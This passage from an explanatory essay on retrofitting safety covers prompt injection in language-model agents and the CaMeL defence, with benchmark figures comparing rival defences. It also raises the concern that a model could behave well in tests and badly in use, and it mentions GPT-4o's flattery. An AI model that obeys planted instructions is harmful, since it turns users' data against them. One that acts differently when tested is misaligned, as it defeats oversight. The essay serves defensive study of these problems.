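These increases were not statistically significant. The only significant increase was for faults from the planning stage, which took three times as long to fix in the first round of testing as in the first review. The increase was also far below a hundredfold among the slowest tenth of fixes.

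These results are strong evidence against a universal rule, but they reveal little about retrofits. The projects were small, with a median of six people, about two months and 4,200 lines of code. All of them used one management method, promoted by the institute where two of the researchers worked. Most importantly, the data stop at delivery, and retrofits come later. Menzies and colleagues reply that earlier studies had reported steep increases even before delivery, so finding none here still counts against the rule. But engineers from IBM and Toshiba have reported ratios above 100 to 1 for faults fixed after delivery in large projects, though outsiders cannot check their data.

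Correcting a fault is also different from adding something the design has no place for. A programmer can fix a mistyped condition in ten minutes at any stage. If one fault in a thousand requires a new architecture, it won't noticeably change the median repair time or the threshold for the slowest tenth, but it may take more work than all the others together. Menzies and colleagues mention a million-line missile defence system in which late changes stayed fairly cheap, which Boehm attributed to a process that removed the architectural risks early.

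The rule of 100 therefore can't show whether a particular retrofit is practical. Bounds checks reduced performance at Google by a third of a percent, while changing the explosive in the W88 would have cost more than $3 billion. The difference depended much more on where in the system the change had to be made than on how late it was made.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Language models do have an architectural weakness of the kind the argument describes. A model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents it reads as one series of tokens, with no firm boundary between them. It can therefore treat a sentence in an email as an order. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it is most dangerous when the model works as an agent that can send messages or move money. Williams-King and colleagues compare it to memory attacks on C++ programs,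 in which the computer treats an attacker's data as part of the program.

Developers can train a model to give some instructions priority over others, but training only makes the model less likely to follow the wrong ones. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) argues that a detector that is right 99% of the time is inadequate for security, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

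CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, puts a boundary around the model instead of inside it. It uses two language models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. Willison gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
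2. The interpreter runs the program and fetches the email. The planning model never sees the email's text.
3. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter tags the address as coming from an untrusted email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. If Bob's address is already on a trusted list, the reminder goes out. If not, the assistant asks the user.

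A planted instruction can still change the address the second model returns, but it can't add a step to the program or remove the tag. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the tags record where each piece of data came from and who may read it. The policies are fixed rules in ordinary code, so applying them doesn't depend on a model's judgement. The interpreter is close to the mechanism Anderson wanted in 1972, except that engineers can put it around a model designed without it.

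### What the boundary costs

Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, messaging, banking and travel tasks with attacks planted in the data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the original result as nearly all the attacks stopped and a comparable share of the tasks completed. Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, repeated the test with 15 openly available models, most of them small. They compared CaMeL with Progent, in which the model writes its own list of permissions, and with their own design, CapLite, in which code derives the permissions from the tool descriptions and the user's request.

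| Defence | Successful attacks out of 13,935 | Ordinary tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| CaMeL | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped about 99% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but agents using it completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks as they did without it. Many of the small models failed to write programs that the interpreter could run, one of them in 68% of attempts. Such a failure is inconvenient but safe, like an arming switch that sticks open and keeps a weapon from detonating. Progent's mistakes were more serious because a badly written permission could let an attack through.

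Xu and colleagues were promoting a rival system, and CaMeL's developers had designed it for larger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested a version of CaMeL for groups of agents and found that more capable models tended to lose less usefulness. They also found that CaMeL's guarantee doesn't automatically hold when several protected agents pass work to one another, so engineers have to extend the boundary to the messages between them.

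CaMeL needs considerable extra computing even with a stronger model. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured nearly three times as many tokens for the median task with OpenAI's GPT-4o. *AttriGuard* (2026), which also presents a competing defence, reports an average of 165 seconds per task with a Gemini model, against 11 seconds without protection. Google's bounds checks needed little extra computing because each one is a simple comparison, whereas CaMeL has one model write a program and often needs another to read the data.

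Users also have to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison warns that people start to approve everything if the assistant asks for approval too often. A paper discussed in his later post, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025), acknowledges that such boundaries work by preventing agents from doing arbitrary tasks. People often want an agent because it can respond freely to what it reads, and an agent that may act only on its original plan can't do that.

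The boundary also covers only actions, so a planted sentence can still make a summary false. Because CaMeL treats the user as trusted, it does nothing about a user who asks for help with a weapon. Classifiers are meant to catch such requests. A classifier on a hosted model can have access to every request and answer, so when it misses a harmful one, it has misclassified the text. The argument's first step, about access, doesn't explain that kind of failure.

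CaMeL is therefore a partial counterexample to the argument. Williams-King and colleagues accept that engineers can sometimes retrofit safety in this way, by building a secure layer on top of an existing system. They would prefer AI systems designed from the start to give mathematical guarantees, but they acknowledge that some of what those guarantees would have to cover, such as human intentions, is very hard to express formally. Willison knows of no reliable way to make a language model itself follow instructions in one kind of text and ignore them in another. Nobody yet knows, then, how to design a model from the start to resist prompt injection, which would be the alternative to adding a layer like CaMeL afterwards.

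### Where hardware and AI models differ

Lessons from warheads and reactors apply to AI models only in part. Several differences make late safety easier for AI, at least when the developer hosts the model:

- **Updates are cheap.** A developer can change a filter for every user within a day, while American railroads took twelve years to install train control.
- **Replacement is fast.** A safeguard that won't fit the current AI model can often go into the next one soon afterwards, while the refurbished W76 warhead will go without a safer explosive for decades.
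- **Tests don't destroy the product.** People can attack a classifier repeatedly without damaging it, but engineers who want to know how a strong link behaves in a fire have to burn it.
- **Copies are identical.** Two strong links from the same factory may differ slightly, but two copies of a model's weights don't.

Sandia's engineers couldn't predict what a burned circuit board would do, but they had a complete diagram of the intact one. Nobody has a comparable diagram of a large language model, which makes safety harder to add. Probes can flag harmful answers without revealing how the model produces them, so engineers have much less basis for saying they have covered every route to a failure.

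AI safeguards also face people who learn from each attempt, whereas a fire doesn't adapt to a weapon's strong link. Coded locks and cockpit doors have to stop people too, but a thief who has stolen one weapon can't practise on thousands of others, while anyone with an account can repeatedly try to get past a chatbot's safeguards. Williams-King and colleagues point to research on image-recognition models, where about 9,000 papers on deliberately misleading pictures produced no lasting defence. A safeguard's failure rate against last year's attacks may therefore be a poor guide to how often it will fail against new ones.

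Tests can also mislead because some systems behave differently when they are tested. Some malicious software stays inactive when it detects signs of a test environment. Williams-King and colleagues warn that an advanced model could similarly behave well in tests and badly in use. Tests of a nuclear weapon's weak link don't have this problem, because the part melts at the same temperature in a laboratory as in a burning aircraft.

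The weak link has no real equivalent in AI. ENDS is convincing because the materials make the weapon harmless before its protection fails. In language models the order tends to be reversed, since even harmless further training can wear away refusals and presumably leaves the dangerous knowledge in place. A developer can imitate a weak link fairly well for crashes by programming its server to refuse every request if the classifier stops running. But a classifier that mislabels a request is still running, so the mistake doesn't trigger the refusal.

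### Releasing a model in order to learn

OpenAI made the best-known case for accepting that some safety work will come late. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) and other statements from that year, it argued that a company can't foresee in the laboratory all the ways people will use or misuse a model. It therefore favoured releasing a series of gradually more capable systems, watching how people used them, and improving the safeguards each time. OpenAI also thought that a gradual transition would give the public and governments time to understand the technology and decide how to regulate it, while suddenly releasing a very powerful system would not. On this view, it is better to make mistakes early, while systems are weaker and the stakes are lower.

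This is close to Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. Ordinary engineering also gives it some support. Google tried its bounds checks on a few services before adding them to the rest, and much of what it learned could not be seen until the code ran. OpenAI recognised the flattery problem in GPT-4o only after release.

But GPT-4o was a favourable case, because the fault was easy to notice and the model was on OpenAI's own servers. Gradual release works less well when a fault stays hidden until someone exploits it, or when the first serious failure does damage that no update can undo. It offers little protection once a developer has published the weights. The company that decides when a model is safe enough to release also earns money from releasing it, so its judgement about the stakes needs an outside check.

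The policy also depends on how much the next system differs from the last. A developer that learns from one model's misuse can filter the training data of its successor, even if the lesson comes too late for the first model. This works as long as models improve in small enough steps that the successor's problems resemble those already seen.
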